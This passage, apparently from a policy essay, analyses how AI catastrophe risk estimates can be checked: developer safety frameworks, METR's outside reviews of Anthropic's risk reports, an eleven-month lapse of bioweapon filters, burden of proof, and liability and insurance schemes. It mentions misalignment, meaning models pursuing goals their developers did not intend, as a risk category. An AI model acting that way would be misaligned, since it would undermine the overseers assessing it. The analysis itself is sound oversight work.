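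How much the spread of estimates matters depends on the decision. The lowest and highest probabilities in the AI experts' range differ by a factor of 48, but the expected shortfall (ES) they imply at α = 0.99 differs by a factor of four, from at least 2 billion deaths to 8 billion. A rule based on ES would therefore treat these experts much more alike than one based on probability.

Another reader raised a problem that none of these replies solves, that AI risk has no natural baseline. An asteroid's baseline is the chance of impact if nobody does anything. There is no equivalent for AI because people build it, and developers try to make it controllable as part of making it useful. A probability of doom therefore means little until the forecaster says which precautions she assumes. Saeri and colleagues dealt with this by asking each expert for two sets of answers, one of which assumed cost-effective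 precautions.

I think the objection shows that a survey median shouldn't be treated as a measurement, but it doesn't show that governments would decide better without estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind each figure, and they praise the XPT for doing so. Forecasters can do this before any outcome is known.

### Results and method

We can hold someone accountable for results by comparing what she forecast or promised with what happened, or for method by asking how she reached her figure, what evidence she used, what would change her mind and whether she corrects her mistakes.

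| Who answers | To whom | For results | For method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Whoever pays for or uses the forecast | A score once the outcome is known | Published reasons, evidence and revisions |
| AI developer | Regulators, courts, investors | Fines and damages | A published safety policy and risk reports that outsiders can review |
| Regulator | Legislature, courts, public | Harm that it failed to prevent | The level of risk it accepts, and why |

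Forecasts of an AI catastrophe can't be checked against outcomes until it is too late, so forecasters have to be judged mostly on their methods. A good method doesn't guarantee a good estimate, and a forecaster can satisfy a demand for reasons with a long document. But outsiders can at least see whether she revises her estimate in response to new evidence. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published revised forecasts of when AI will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. After reading new evidence about the speed of AI progress, all of them expected it in 2027. They also asked readers to point out errors in their modelling.

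### What developers have to estimate and publish

Two sets of rules now refer to the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code asks them to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it accepts verbal ratings as well as numbers. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including for models used only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that a company that violates its own policy faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company can also make its policy harder to violate by writing it vaguely.

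Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues looked for a maximum, given as a probability and a severity, but found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. They argue that a company without a stated limit sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders can't easily examine that implicit limit. The study measures what companies have written down, so a company could behave better or worse than its score.

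The policies can also change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute between Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and that its separate compliance policy had no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. A numerical limit would not prevent such changes, but it would let outsiders see their size.

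Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its main conclusions in words. Its section headings describe expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) as "low" and severe undetected misalignment as "very unlikely". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" since the previous report. Readers can't tell from this whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. Experts A and B could both call their estimates low, since each gives the disaster a 0.5% chance a year.

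### Checking the parts that meet data

Part of a risk model can be tested even if the catastrophe never happens. Murray and colleagues, for example, would compare numerical cybercrime forecasts with yearly losses. Such records can reveal large errors much faster than small ones. Suppose attackers succeed ten times a year on average, and a model predicts that AI will raise this to 100. One year of records would be enough to tell whether the average had risen that far, because a year with only ten successes is almost impossible if the average is 100. If the model instead predicts a rise to 12, an 80% chance of detecting the rise requires about 17 years of records, even if nothing else changes. Investigators would also need to know which attacks used AI.

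Near misses give evidence about safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on conversations with the company's contractors. Anthropic then downgraded its February verdict on that risk. An estimate that assumed the filters were always on was wrong, and the company could discover this without anyone building a weapon.

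Near misses are weak evidence of how failures combine. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail together, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If they share a cause, such as a faulty software update, all three could fail together as often as one time in a hundred. Records of single failures would look the same in both cases, although the risk of catastrophe could differ by a factor of 10,000.

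Expert A's and expert B's tables agree about every outcome except the disaster, so cybercrime records and near misses would not usually show which expert is more accurate. These records and near misses could help if the experts explained why they disagree. For example, B might expect a loss of $10 trillion because she thinks power grids would take months to restart after an attack, while A expects $100 billion because A thinks they would take days. Smaller blackouts would then be evidence about restart times.

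### Outside review of a developer's estimate

Most of the evidence about a new model belongs to the company that built it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, on terms that varied between reviews.

In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the company's use of a staff survey, citing the sample size, the framing and earlier evidence that people answer such questions poorly. A reviewer can find a weak inference like this without knowing the true risk.

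A review in October was much lighter: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

METR had far more access for its two November reviews. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

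One of the two, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises that threshold as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with the speed-up plausibly due to AI.

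*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Only someone who had seen both versions could have found this difference. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

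The other November document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates the current speed of progress. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A composite of many benchmarks gave 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

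Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but it noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow progress down, and he wants Congress to see the full document. METR's earlier exercise with four companies, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had no important redactions beyond those noted in the report.

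The missing analysis matters for tail estimates because the LEAP experts' median chance of a catastrophe by 2050 was five times higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how far to trust the reviewer. They would normally check how often the reviewer's past "low" verdicts were right, but no such record exists for catastrophes.

A reviewer could ask experts A and B where their disaster figures came from, and might find an arithmetic mistake or a missing source. But if both had reasoned carefully from different assumptions, the review would end with two defensible figures a hundredfold apart, either of which could fairly be summarized as "catastrophic risk is low."

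### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

METR's 95% interval for the speed-up, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold of 2, so whichever side has the burden of proof would fail to meet it. Outsiders couldn't use the estimate to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic couldn't use it to show that it hasn't. Anthropic settled the question itself in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, saying that it had met the threshold on the basis of the progress it expected, not what it had observed from current models.

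Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI, because restrictions limit people's freedom. But releasing a dangerous model also exposes people to a risk they did not choose, which is why airlines and drug companies must produce evidence before selling anything.

A regulator could adapt comparative backtests, in which a bank's forecasts have to beat those of a standard method. It would publish a standard estimate of the probability and size of each kind of AI disaster, and a developer would have to use that estimate unless it could justify a lower one. A bank can justify its own forecasts with a few years of losses, but an AI developer would have no disasters to show which estimate was better, so the standard one would always apply.

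Developers would therefore have to rely on evidence-backed arguments about how their systems work, which companies call safety cases. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in a safety case's conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every step. A developer who is 99% sure of each of the ten claims an argument depends on can be only about 90% sure of its conclusion, assuming the errors are independent. To be 99.5% sure of the conclusion, the developer would have to be 99.95% sure of each claim. A regulator who demanded much more confidence than that would in effect be banning the product. The British nuclear sector avoids this problem by capping the reliability claimed for software and backing the software with a separate safeguard.

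The regulator's choice of standard estimate would also decide in advance whether A's or B's estimate applied. If it adopted B's table, a developer who agreed with A could never show that the disaster would cost only $100 billion, and anyone who agreed with B would face the same problem if it adopted A's. The rule does not settle which estimate is right, but it does give the developer a reason to limit the damage. A company that let only one regional power operator use its model could show from its contracts that a failure would not black out a continent, and an inspector could check that.

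A standard based on what other companies do would be much weaker. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers already measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a company pay for harm after it happens, which gives the company a reason to be careful. This stops working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, in which case lawyers call the company judgment-proof. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that few if any parties, including insurers, could pay for an extreme catastrophe, and that even governments could not pay for an existential one.

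Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is liable for the whole disaster in the tables of A and B, and an insurer covers the first $100 billion.

| Average yearly cost of the disaster | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| To everyone | $0.5 billion | $50 billion |
| To the developer, without insurance | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| To the insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The developer bears the full cost under A's table, so it has the right incentive, but it bears only a tenth under B's, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest. The insurer would charge the same premium whichever expert it believed, so an insurance market can't distinguish A from B unless somebody covers losses above $100 billion, where their estimates differ.

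The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller harm suggests that the company was also risking an uninsurable one. Suppose a court decides that the conduct behind a $10 billion accident had a 1% chance of causing the disaster instead. It would add $1 billion using A's figure for the disaster or $100 billion using B's, and would have to choose between them without evidence. Trout also objects that the idea would stretch American law on punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Related smaller harms may be hard to find, and juries' estimates would vary so much that a company might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety.

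Trout would collect the money in advance. Developers of large models would have to join a government indemnity scheme and pay a fee for every training run:

1. A government agency lists disaster scenarios and estimates how bad each would be.
2. Experts, including the developers, estimate once a year how likely each scenario is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Payments under the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, are meant to keep them honest.
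3. The agency sets fees from those estimates, so a developer can see which risks it has to reduce to pay less.
4. The fees help to fund safety research, with larger public contributions to projects that attract many private backers.

The scheme has precedents in US government support for terrorism insurance and nuclear power. But nuclear operators paid a fee based on each plant's maximum output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully. Trout's fee would reward precautions if the experts noticed them.

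A developer has a reason to understate the risk. Trout would pay much more for honest answers, or leave out each company's own estimates when setting its fee, and would make sure that most respondents were independent. Participants also could not survey one another beforehand, since the truth serum depends on predictions based on private knowledge. But the XPT and LEAP already publish expert opinion on AI catastrophe, so respondents could look up much of what they must not know for the scheme to work.

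The fee would also depend on whose estimates were used. If it were proportional to the estimated chance of extinction from AI by 2100, it would be about eight times higher using the estimates of the XPT's AI experts than using those of its superforecasters.

Experts A and B would give identical answers to Trout's survey because it covers only how likely the disaster is. They differ a hundredfold on how bad it would be, which the agency would estimate without any survey or payment rule to test its figure. The average yearly cost behind the fee would be $0.5 billion with A's figure and $50 billion with B's. The agency could at least publish its figure and reasons, so that developers, courts and voters could challenge them before any disaster.
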